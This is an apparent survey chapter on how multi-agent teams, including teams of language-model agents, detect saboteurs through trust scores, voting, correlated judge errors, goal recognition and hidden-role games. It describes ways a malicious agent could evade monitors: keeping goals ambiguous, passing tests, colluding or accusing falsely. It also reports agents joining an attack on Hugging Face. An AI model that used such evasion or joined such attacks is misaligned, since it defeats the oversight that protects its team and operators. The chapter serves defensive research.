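Discounting reports by past accuracy works against a reporter that always lies, but a reporter can also tell the truth at first and lie later. Suppose a reporter has often given teammates scores between 0.8 and 1, and the observer's own dealings with those teammates produced 18 good and 2 bad outcomes. TRAVOS then estimates the reporter's accuracy at 0.82. If the reporter now claims 1,000 good outcomes for an accomplice, TRAVOS counts the claim as about 25 good and 1.6 bad, compared with 1.1 and 0.4 for the same claim from a stranger. Zhang (2013), who proposed a common test market for trust models, notes that designers have claimed high effectiveness for models that more intelligent attacks may defeat.

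Limiting the total influence of reports gives some protection against false ones. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each language-model agent keep its own record of its peers and mix it with others' reports in fixed proportions, instead of adding up counts. For example, an agent may have recorded eight good and two bad outcomes for a teammate, while others falsely report 1,000 bad ones. Adding the counts produces a score of 0.01, while a mixture with a 70% weight on the agent's own record produces 0.53. However, this also limits the influence of honest warnings about a new danger.

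False accusations can do harm even if they are soon rejected. The traffic broker suspends every member involved in a reported conflict until it has examined the case, so an attacker could get honest vehicles suspended by repeatedly reporting conflicts. Müller and colleagues don't test this attack.

### Failures that belong to the whole team

The scores described so far are based on outcomes that each came from one teammate. When a team writes a report together and it is wrong, lowering everyone's score would punish honest members as much as the saboteur.

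*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a measure called counterfactual blame for negotiations between language-model agents. It considers only failed votes in which the deal would have passed if any one of the rejecting agents had accepted. An agent's blame is the share of these votes in which it voted no. This identifies agents that repeatedly cast decisive votes against deals. But if a deal needs three of four votes and three saboteurs reject it, no single vote would have changed the result, so the round does not count toward anyone's blame. The trust score combines blame with other measures, including how often other agents accept an agent's proposals.

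The Shapley value, from game theory, handles such cases better. It adds the members to the team one at a time, records how much the result changes when each one joins, and averages over all possible orders. Suppose three agents vote on an answer, and A and B are right while C is wrong. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or an empty team 0. A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.83 and C gets −0.67, and the three values add up to the team's reward of 1. The calculation needs the result for every possible subgroup, of which there are 32 for five agents and over a million for 20.

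### Credibility weights in language-model teams

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, use Shapley values to decide how much each agent's answer should count. Every agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. The system can average the agents' answers as embeddings, weighted by credibility, and return the answer closest to the average. Alternatively, it can give the answers and the credibility scores to a coordinating language model, which writes the final answer. The team then receives a reward $R$ between −1 and 1 for the quality of that answer, and each agent's credibility $C$ changes according to its contribution $c$:

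$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \eta\, c\, R)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast credibility changes. Shapley values are practical only if the agents answer separately and no language model combines the answers, because otherwise every subgroup would have to repeat the task. In other cases, a judge model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution. The agents never see these estimates, so they can't adapt to them.

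The update is wrong if $c$ is a Shapley value exactly as the paper defines it. Suppose A is right while C and D are wrong, so the team fails and $R = -1$. A's Shapley value is 0.67, and C and D each have −0.83. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's credibility falls by 6.7%, while C's and D's each rise by 8.3%. The update makes sense if $c$ measures how strongly an agent shaped the answer, whether for better or worse. The implementation may use such a measure, since Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains even for teams whose agents don't communicate.

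The main tests used two honest agents and three that added subtle errors. The agents ran on small open models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the final answers. Some teams had random links between members, and others formed a chain ordered by credibility. The table gives the accuracy with credibility scores, followed by the change in percentage points from the same coordinator without them.

| Agents' model | Team | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mathematics and statistics exams (MMLU) | Research questions |
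|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Random links | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52% (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Chain | 43% (+20) | 44% (+16) | 84% (+20) |
| Mistral (7B) | Random links | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 86% (+14) |
| Mistral (7B) | Chain | 13% (+11) | 32% (+6) | 77% (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Random links | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 59% (+17) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Chain | 60% (+10) | 52% (+10) | 90% (+5) |

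Credibility scores helped in 17 of these 18 comparisons, which is good evidence that they work against a majority of saboteurs in this setting. The size of the benefit is less certain. Ebrahimi and colleagues report a benefit of 6 to 30 points for every model and task, but their table shows changes from −7 to +51. The 51-point gain would mean that the coordinator without scores got only 1% of research questions right, which may reflect a problem with that baseline.

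Other recent systems obtain the scores differently. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate each other's solutions in each round, and ratings from agents with better reputations count for more. If most agents were saboteurs, they could therefore raise each other's reputations. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a moving average of each agent's performance to assign future tasks. The moving average has the same effect as a forgetting factor, so agents can recover from old mistakes.

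The system of Ebrahimi and colleagues can tolerate a malicious majority because its information about who was right comes from outside the team. The reward and the judge's estimates must therefore be sound, and an attacker who could influence either would control every agent's credibility. Good feedback may also be hard to get outside benchmarks. Someone can check the answer to a school mathematics problem immediately, but a flaw in a contract may take years to appear, after the agents' credibility has already affected many other decisions.

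## Combining the judgements of several observers

Several members of a team can usually judge a given teammate, and their verdicts may differ. The team's designer has to decide who watches whom and how many objections are enough to flag a teammate.

### One objection or several

Kazari and colleagues (2025) mention that a team can flag a teammate as soon as any observer objects, or only when at least $u > 1$ observers do. They tested only the first rule.

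Suppose nine observers watch a healthy teammate for an episode, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is $0.99^9$, or 91.4%, so a rule that needs only one objection flags the healthy teammate in 8.6% of episodes. Exactly one observer objects in 8.3% of episodes, and two or more object in about 0.34%. Requiring two objections cuts false alarms by a factor of about 25, but it misses more attacks, especially when each observer notices only some of them.

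| Objections needed | Healthy teammate flagged | Attack flagged, if each observer notices 30% | Attack flagged, if each observer notices 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | about 0.000001% | 10% | 98% |

A fairer comparison gives both rules the same team false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, each observer may raise a false alarm in only 0.11% of episodes under the one-objection rule, but in 1.7% under the two-objection rule. The two-objection rule therefore lets observers use much more sensitive thresholds, which can catch some of the attacks it would otherwise miss.

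The two-objection rule also needs at least two observers for every teammate. In Pistonball, where ten pistons in a row watch only their neighbors, the piston at each end has only one observer, so the team could never flag it.

### When observers share mistakes

These figures hold only if observers err independently, but observers often err for the same reason. A healthy robot that slips on a wet floor looks odd to everyone who sees it. Suppose that in 0.4% of episodes something makes all nine observers object to a healthy teammate, and that in the other episodes each observer independently errs 0.6% of the time. Each observer still errs in about 1% of episodes, but the team's false alarm rate changes.

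| Objections needed | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 0.34% | 0.53% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.40% |
| 5 | about 0.000001% | 0.40% |

No voting rule can get below 0.4%, because the observers are unanimously wrong in those episodes. The one-objection rule does slightly better than before because the observers' false alarms overlap, but it misses any attack that fools all of them.

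In this example, the errors of any two observers have a correlation of 0.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured almost the same value among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

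$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Adding more such judges would never raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

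More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli supplied the right answers. Judging sentences is a different task from judging teammates, so the exact figures may not carry over, but observers of a teammate can also struggle with the same cases as each other.

The shared predictors that Kazari and colleagues tested could have this problem, since all observers of a teammate use copies of one network. The copies receive different observations, so they can disagree, but anything the network failed to learn is missing from all of them. The tests used the one-objection rule, under which overlapping false alarms do no harm, so they don't show how much sharing would harm a team that needs two objections.

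### Looking for disagreement in a helicopter team

Observers can also compare teammates' plans with each other instead of scoring each teammate against its own past behavior. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) developed this approach for simulated helicopter pilots, which often failed in ways that a human spectator noticed quickly but none of the pilots did.

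In one run, three pilots were flying to a waypoint where two attackers were supposed to land while a scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor didn't register the waypoint, so that attacker kept flying with the scout while the other landed. Each pilot believed the others were coordinating with it because it had received no message to the contrary.

The proposed monitor works as follows:

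1. A pilot compares each teammate's visible behavior with a library of the team's plans and keeps every plan that fits. This is a simple form of goal inference.
2. It combines these into hypotheses about the whole team, each of which assigns one plan to every member. The pilot knows its own plan.
3. It selects one hypothesis and raises an alarm if that hypothesis assigns different plans to different members.

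The second step usually leaves several hypotheses, because some plans look alike for some members. The table shows how the team's four plans look from outside; "stop" means landing or hovering in place.

| Plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to the waypoint | fly | fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | stop | fly |
| Halt on orders | stop | stop |
| Join the scout | fly | stop |

A scout that flies on may still be heading for the waypoint or may already be looking for the enemy.

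### Why one monitor can't avoid both kinds of error

The monitor's errors depend on which hypothesis it selects. If it always selects the one with the fewest different plans, it never raises a false alarm. When all members follow the same plan, the true hypothesis is among the candidates and has only one plan, so the selected hypothesis must also have only one.

A monitor that always selects the hypothesis with the most disagreement never misses a failure. When two team members follow different plans, the true hypothesis contains at least two plans, so the selected one must as well. This assumes that the candidates always include the plan each member is really following.

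Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can both detect every disagreement and avoid false alarms. Suppose a teammate behaves identically under plans A and B, and the monitor is following A. Whichever plan the teammate is following, the monitor must choose between the same two candidates, A and B. A fixed rule always chooses the same one, so it either misses the disagreement when the teammate is following B or raises a false alarm when the teammate is following A.

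They tested the rules on the eight ways three pilots can each see or miss the waypoint. The pilots disagree whenever some see it and others don't.

| Case | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Scout | Attacker 1 monitors, most agreement | Attacker 1 monitors, most disagreement | Scout monitors, most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | saw it | saw it | saw it | correctly silent | false alarm | correctly silent |
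| 2 | missed it | saw it | saw it | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 3 | saw it | missed it | saw it | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 4 | missed it | missed it | saw it | failure undetected | alarm | alarm |
| 5 | saw it | saw it | missed it | failure undetected | alarm | alarm |
| 6 | missed it | saw it | missed it | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 7 | saw it | missed it | missed it | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| 8 | missed it | missed it | missed it | correctly silent | false alarm | correctly silent |

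The two false alarms occurred in the only two cases without disagreement. A monitor that looks for the most disagreement therefore raised an alarm in all eight cases, so its alarms could not be used to tell whether the team had failed.

Kaminka and Tambe suggest running both rules and checking with the team, for example by radio, only when the results differ. But the results differ in four cases, including case 1, in which everything is normal, so a team that rarely fails would still be checking most of the time.

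The whole approach relies on detecting disagreement, so it cannot catch the error in Case 8, where all three pilots have missed the waypoint but agree with each other.

### Watching the key agents

A distributed version avoids both kinds of error. Every pilot monitors the others using the most-agreement rule, and the team acts on any pilot's alarm, which is safe because no pilot raises a false one.

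In case 4, attacker 1 can't tell which plan the scout is following. But the scout knows it is waiting at the waypoint, and under that plan the attackers should have stopped. They are still flying, so the scout detects the failure. The impossibility proof doesn't apply here because it concerns a single monitor, and each pilot knows its own plan, which the others don't.

The guarantee depends on what Kaminka and Tambe call key agents. A member is a key agent for two plans if its visible behavior under one can never be mistaken for its behavior under the other. In the table of plans, any two rows differ in at least one column, so there is a key agent for every pair of plans. The scheme detects every disagreement without false alarms if:

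- all members are supposed to follow the same team plan at any time, with no subteams on different plans;
- every pair of plans has a key agent;
- every member can observe the key agents;
- the plan a member is following is always among the candidates;
- every member uses the most-agreement rule.

The proof is about two members that follow different plans, A and B, and the key agent for that pair. If the key agent follows A, the member following B sees behavior that can't fit B and raises an alarm. If the key agent follows B, the member following A raises one. If the key agent follows a third plan, C, its behavior still can't fit both A and B, because it is a key agent for them, so at least one of the two members notices a difference.

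Kaminka and Tambe count all three pilots as key agents, but by their proof one attacker and the scout would be enough, because both attackers look the same under every plan. A team with ten attackers would still need to watch only two members.

Watching only some members has a drawback if a member is malicious. Suppose the pilots watch only attacker 2 and the scout, and attacker 1 misses the waypoint, as in case 2. The only pilot that notices is attacker 1 itself, when attacker 2 lands. An attacker with a broken sensor would report this, but a malicious one would keep quiet. Watching everyone solves this when the other members can tell the malicious pilot's behavior from what the plan requires. But an alarm still shows a pilot only that it and a teammate disagree, not which of them is wrong.

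### Choosing watchers when some members lie

Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, study who should watch whom when members may lie. In their model, truthful members report correctly on everyone they watch, while corrupt members can report anything and may coordinate their lies. The model dates from the 1960s, when Preparata, Metze and Chien used it for computer components that test each other.

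Identifying every corrupt member requires a lot of monitoring. If up to $t$ members may be corrupt, each member needs at least $t$ watchers. With fewer, all of a member's watchers could be corrupt, and nobody else could contradict their reports. A team of 100 with up to 20 corrupt members would need at least 2,000 watching assignments.

Alon and colleagues show that a team can classify almost all its members with far fewer assignments. Each member needs only a fixed number of watchers, however large the team is, provided that truthful members are in the majority and the network of watchers is an expander. In an expander, every small group has many links to members outside it. With a clear truthful majority and members that watch each other in pairs, the method works as follows:

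1. Keep only the links between members that vouch for each other.
2. Divide the team into groups connected by these links. All members of a group are of the same type, because a truthful member never vouches for a corrupt one.
3. Find the group that contains more than half the team. It must be truthful, and the expander ensures that it exists.
4. Believe this group's reports about the members it watches.

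If truthful members barely outnumber corrupt ones, classification is still possible, but the computation can become impractically long.

Identifying honest members depends as much on who watches whom as on how many members are honest. If removing a few members would break the network into small pieces, corrupt members at those points can prevent anyone from identifying a single truthful member with certainty, even when 99% are truthful. This can happen in a very large grid of traffic lights that watch only their neighbors. Having each light watch enough randomly chosen lights would avoid the problem.

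*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) argues that corrupt members can gain by accusing each other, because this makes truthful members harder to identify. A member that exposes a saboteur may therefore be a saboteur too. An earlier method for finding a truthful member had assumed that corrupt members always vouch for each other.

### False accusations

If a team removes a member whenever one observer objects, a malicious observer can have every sound teammate removed. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) limits this damage for robot swarms. It assumes that an honest robot never accuses another honest robot, so whenever one robot accuses another, at least one of the two is bad.

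In their example, seven robots search for a target, and robots 1 and 6 report false locations. Robots 0 and 5 travel to these locations, find nothing and accuse robots 1 and 6 respectively. Robot 3 has seen the real target and accuses both. Each robot forwards the accusations it receives, then finds the largest set of accuser-accused pairs in which no robot appears twice. The robots pair 0 with 1 and 3 with 6, and stop believing all four. They still trust robots 2, 4 and 5.

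The team loses two honest observers, which is the most that two bad robots can discredit, because every pair contains at least one bad robot. If one malicious robot accused all six of its teammates, the rule would discredit only that robot and one teammate.

The rule catches every bad robot only if, for every group of bad robots, at least as many honest robots accuse a member of the group. If robot 3 had been the only accuser, it could have appeared in only one pair, and either robot 1 or robot 6 would have remained trusted.

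Wardega and colleagues compare their accusation rule with a standard defense in which robots discard the most extreme values they receive. To tolerate $F$ bad robots, that defense needs $F+1$ honest robots to observe something before the swarm changes its decision. The accusation rule needs only one honest observer and does not require $F$ to be known. It also requires a network connectivity of only $F+1$ instead of $2F+1$. However, it depends on a trusted authority that gives each robot an identity, and on honest robots never making mistakes.

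The second assumption would fail with the detectors described earlier. In a team of ten that all watch each other, there are 90 pairs of observer and teammate. If each pair independently produces a false accusation in 1% of episodes, at least one false accusation occurs in 60% of episodes, and the rule then discredits two sound members. The rule is better suited to clear evidence, such as an observer finding no target at a reported location, than to an anomaly score.

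### What an honest majority buys

A vote can tolerate mistakes better, but it needs enough honest voters. Suppose a team of ten removes a member when five of the other nine object. Four malicious members have too few votes to remove an honest one, and the six honest members can still remove a malicious one.

With five malicious members, no voting threshold works, because the team would need six votes to protect its honest members but only five honest members could vote against a malicious one. Each half could vouch for its own members and accuse the other half, and an outsider would receive the same reports whichever half was honest. Past records of each accuser's accuracy could break the tie, but only if the malicious members hadn't already built up good records.

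The guarantee for four malicious members also holds only if honest observers always notice misbehavior. If each notices it 80% of the time, independently, at least five of the six object in only 66% of episodes. Lowering the threshold would catch more malicious members, but it would also let the four of them remove honest members.

The assumption that most agents are honest failed in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a shared message board during tests joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

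### Copies of one model

Even without a malicious majority, a team of copies of one language model may have few independent votes. If a planted instruction leads one copy to judge a saboteur harmless, it will probably lead most of the others to the same judgement.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. Two judges trained from the same model that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average for pairs of different models was 0.24. Adding the second of these judges to a panel increased the panel's effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

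Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Three frontier models from different providers were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Mixing strong and weaker models helped more. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

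However, the effective number doesn't measure accuracy. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while the three frontier models from different providers reached 93.3% on their own. A team that replaces good observers with poor ones to gain independence may get worse verdicts.

The average correlation between judges can fall even while the majority's decisions become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that this could happen when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges. They recommend checking for shared mistakes on a small set of examples with known answers before choosing a voting rule. For a team that watches its own members, this would mean planting known saboteurs and recording which observers miss them, though the test can find only the blind spots its designers think to look for.

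## Inferring a teammate's goal from its actions

An observer may notice that a teammate is behaving oddly without knowing what it is trying to do. A warehouse robot that leaves its usual route could be avoiding a spill or heading for a room it has no reason to enter. Goal recognition is the task of finding the goal that would explain an agent's actions. Plan recognition also infers the sequence of actions the agent is following.

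*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) distinguishes between observed agents that help the observer by announcing what they do, agents that ignore the observer, and agents that deliberately obstruct it. Pereira's methods are for agents that don't know or don't care that they are being watched. A malicious teammate probably knows it is being watched, so results from such methods may be too optimistic for a team that suspects sabotage.

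### Plan libraries and planners

One way to recognize a goal is to match the observed actions against a plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal. Kaminka and Tambe's helicopter pilot agents used a small library to notice when teammates were following different plans. Matching is fast, but somebody has to write every plan in advance. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the number of hypotheses can grow exponentially when plans consist of many nested steps. Matching also works poorly when an agent pursues two goals at once, because the best plan for both is often not a combination of the two separate plans.

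Recognition by planning replaces the library with a description of the relevant facts about the world and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. A planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions to reach a goal, then builds plans as the observer needs them. Ramírez and Geffner note in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* that any library without loops can be converted into such a description, but the reverse is not true.

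Their first method, from 2009, kept a goal as a candidate only if one of the optimal plans for it contained the observed actions. A single unnecessary step could therefore rule out every goal. The 2010 method gives each goal a probability instead.

### Comparing two costs

For each candidate goal $G$, the planner solves two problems. It finds the cost $c(G,O)$ of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions $O$ in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. It also finds the cost $c(G,\bar O)$ of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference is

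$$\Delta(G) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)$$

A positive difference means that the observed actions were a detour on the way to $G$. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is exponentially less likely to follow expensive plans, so the probability of the observed actions is proportional to $e^{-\beta c(G,O)}$ and the probability of not seeing them is proportional to $e^{-\beta c(G,\bar O)}$. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives a logistic function:

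$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. When it is close to zero, every likelihood is close to 0.5 and the observer learns almost nothing. Bayes' rule then combines each likelihood with the goal's prior probability:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Comparing $c(G,O)$ with the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall loses information. Suppose an agent on a grid first moves up, and three possible goals lie above it, one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. Moving up is on a shortest route to all three, so this comparison can't separate them. But avoiding the move would add two steps if the goal is straight ahead and none if it is to one side. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others. If the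 priors are equal, the goal straight ahead has a probability of 47% and the others 27% each.

The formula considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost and one of them contains the observed actions, the likelihood is 0.5, although an agent choosing among the four at random would follow that plan a quarter of the time. A goal with many lowest-cost plans therefore gets too much support.

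### A robot in the wrong corridor

Suppose a warehouse robot should be going to the loading dock, but if compromised it might be going to the fuel store instead. An observer sees it enter the east corridor. With $\beta = 1$, the two goals compare as follows.

| Goal | Cheapest route using the corridor | Cheapest route avoiding it | Difference | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | 12 moves | 10 moves | 2 | 0.12 |
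| Fuel store | 9 moves | 11 moves | −2 | 0.88 |

The corridor fits the hostile goal about seven times better. But if only 1% of robots have that goal, its probability after the observation is

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.01}{0.88 \times 0.01 + 0.12 \times 0.99} = 0.07$$

Most robots seen in the corridor would be harmless, just as most alarms about rare attacks are false, so it would be wrong to shut this one down on that evidence alone.

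If the robot takes the corridor on a second trip, the probability rises to 36%, and after a third it rises to 80%. This assumes that the trips are independent evidence, which would be false if, for example, a spill on the usual route sent a healthy robot through the corridor every time.

### How much the observer needs to see

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, each with an average of between 2 and 20 possible goals. In one, the observer had to work out which word an agent was spelling with stacked blocks. In another, a hacker was trying to break into, vandalize or steal from a set of servers. The table gives the average number of goals that tied for most likely when an exact planner computed the costs. In both tasks, the true goal was always among them.

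| Share of actions observed | Spelling, 20 goals | Hacking, 15 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.23 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.27 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.13 | 1 |

Observing a third of the hacker's actions was almost enough to identify its goal, which is encouraging for a security monitor. However, the hacker always followed an optimal plan, and each figure is an average over only 15 problems. Every candidate goal was an attack, so the test shows only that the method can identify which attack is under way. A team usually needs to know first whether there is an attack at all.

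The main practical drawback is planning time. The observer has to run a planner twice for each goal and repeat those runs as new actions arrive. The exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per spelling problem on 2010 hardware. A fast planner that stopped at its first solution took under a minute, but it missed the true goal every time when given 10% of the actions and about half the time when given 30% or 50%. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used an adapted version of recognition by planning as a benchmark and found it accurate but up to 30 times slower than the paper's own method.

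For navigation, an observer can compute the costs in advance. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a variant that takes the cost of reaching the goal from the agent's last seen position and subtracts the cost of reaching it from the starting point. This needs only route lengths, which don't change while the agent moves. But it ignores how the agent got to its position, so a robot that wandered there gets the same score as one that went directly.

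Pereira uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan for a goal, to avoid running a planner during recognition. If the fuel store is locked, a robot has to get the key before it can enter, so an observer that sees it collect the key has good evidence that it intends to enter.

### Deciding when to look

These methods assume that watching takes no time or resources, but a teammate with its own job can't watch all the time. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) includes the observer's own work in the problem. In one test, a target walks along a corridor with 21 doors towards one that only it knows. At each step, the observer can do its own work for 10 points, lose 2 points to see where the target is, or open a door remotely. Opening the right door when the target is standing there earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100. In the second test, the observer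 moves around a room and has to help the target at the last station it visits. The table gives average scores over 1,000 runs.

| Observer | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Does only its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Attends only to the target | 68.1 | 53.3 |
| Balances both | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Balances both and always sees the target | 223.1 | 104.6 |

The balancing observer did nearly as well as one that could always see the target. In the corridor, it spent the first few steps working, because an early glimpse gives little information about which door the target wants. It then looked once and either opened the door or went back to work before checking again. This timing suits an observer that wants to help, but a team that suspects sabotage may need to look earlier, because the damage could be done before the target's destination is clear. The method is also limited to small problems,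 since the solver couldn't handle more than about 6,000 states.

Amato and Baisero's observer only chooses when to look, but a team could also set up situations in which innocent and hostile goals call for different actions. If the east corridor were on the shortest route to both the dock and the fuel store, the observer would learn nothing from seeing the robot use it. The team could instead send the robot on a delivery for which the corridor is a detour, and each trip through the corridor could then multiply the odds of the hostile goal by about seven. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that the observer's own agent exposed more wrong hypotheses when it played randomly, and this test is a targeted version of that approach. A robot that recognizes the test can defeat it by taking the innocent route during the test.

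### Keeping several goals plausible

An agent can also choose its actions so that observers can't tell which goal it has. Suppose two packages are at factory A, two are at factory B, and a truck must deliver two of the four. An ally can find out which factory each loaded package came from, but an adversary sees only that the truck has loaded two packages. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) uses this example to show how one plan can inform the ally and mislead the adversary.

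There are six possible pairs of packages. If the truck takes one from each factory, the ally still has four pairs to choose from. If it takes both from factory A, the ally knows the exact pair, while the adversary still considers all six possible. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the quality of a plan by

$$\frac{\text{goals the adversary thinks possible} - \text{goals the ally thinks possible}}{\text{number of goals} - 1}$$

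The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4 and the second scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the best possible value. The truck can also plan so that at least a certain number of goals stay possible for the adversary.

The truck is honest in this example, but a saboteur could use the same method against its team, with an accomplice as the ally. If the compromised robot only takes routes that are equally good for reaching the dock and the fuel store, the estimated probability of the hostile goal stays at 1% until the routes to the two places have to diverge.

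The method has two weaknesses that help the team. The planning agent must know what each observer can detect, so a sensor the team keeps secret can expose the agent. The measure also counts possible goals without weighting them by probability, so an observer that does weight them might still find one of the six much more likely than the rest.

### Hidden-role games

Hidden-role games are useful for testing whether an observer can identify saboteurs, because each player is secretly assigned to a side and the assignments are recorded. In the six-player version of Avalon, four players are good and two are evil. In each of up to five rounds, the players propose a party of two to four members for a quest and vote on it. The members of an approved party then secretly choose success or failure, and the quest fails if any member chooses failure. The good side wins if three quests succeed, and the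 evil side wins if three fail. The players talk throughout, and the evil ones lie about their side.

The deductions can be simple for a program that keeps track of constraints. Suppose two of five players are evil, a party of Alice and Bob fails, and then a party of Carol and Dave fails. Each party must have contained an evil player, so Eve must be good and each of the others has a 50% chance of being evil. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) reports that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this problem wrong, with one answer giving all five players a 50% chance of being evil. Larger models solved it but struggled in longer games.

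Their agent, GRAIL, separates this calculation from the conversation:

1. A neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the parties, votes and quest results so far. It learned from over 100,000 recorded games without dialogue.
2. A language model reads the discussion and judges whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. GRAIL turns the answer into a small adjustment early in the game and a larger one later.
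3. An algorithm called belief propagation combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil.
4. GRAIL supports a party only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

The next table shows how often four copies of an agent won as the good side against two evil players. ReCon is an earlier method that prompts a language model several times per turn, and o4-mini is a reasoning model from OpenAI. Each pairing played 20 games.

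| Good side | Evil: random | Evil: ReCon | Evil: DeepSeek-R1 | Evil: o4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 won 57, so there is little evidence that GRAIL plays better. It is much cheaper, since it wrote less than a tenth as much text per round. Its advantage over the other two agents is large. (The paper gives o4-mini's average as 40%, but the four results average 37.5%.)

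GRAIL seems to get most of its strength from players' actions. It still won 75% of its games without using the discussion, while running on a small language model with 8 billion parameters. With the discussion, its beliefs became accurate by the third round instead of the fourth or fifth.

Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL against people. Three copies of GRAIL and one human played against two human saboteurs, and none of the people knew that software was taking part. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini, a promising difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL voted on parties better than the human players did, but it was less certain about human saboteurs than about language models in that role, which suggests that people hide their role better. The human players were novices, so experienced saboteurs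 could be even harder to detect.

### Naming the exact role

Win rates don't show how well an agent identifies individual players, since a side can win even when some of its suspicions are wrong. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng et al., 2025) measures identification directly. Its solver starts with every possible assignment of roles and removes those that contradict a known fact. For example, two votes for failure in a party mean that at least two of its members are evil. The solver then weights each remaining assignment. Every explicit claim that fits the assignment, such as a player's statement of its own role, multiplies the weight by a large factor, while votes and vague suspicions add small amounts. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. The solver needs no training, although a language model translates the conversation into claims and suspicions.

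The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to a player's true role, from the viewpoint of an ordinary good player. The data came from 21 Avalon games and 44 Mafia games, excluding the few in which a good player lied about its role. In Mafia, mafia members hide among bystanders.

| Method | Avalon | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Language model reading the whole conversation | 0.13 | 0.56 |
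| Solver, known facts only | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Solver, with claims, votes and suspicions | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Language model given the solver's probabilities | 0.12 | 0.70 |

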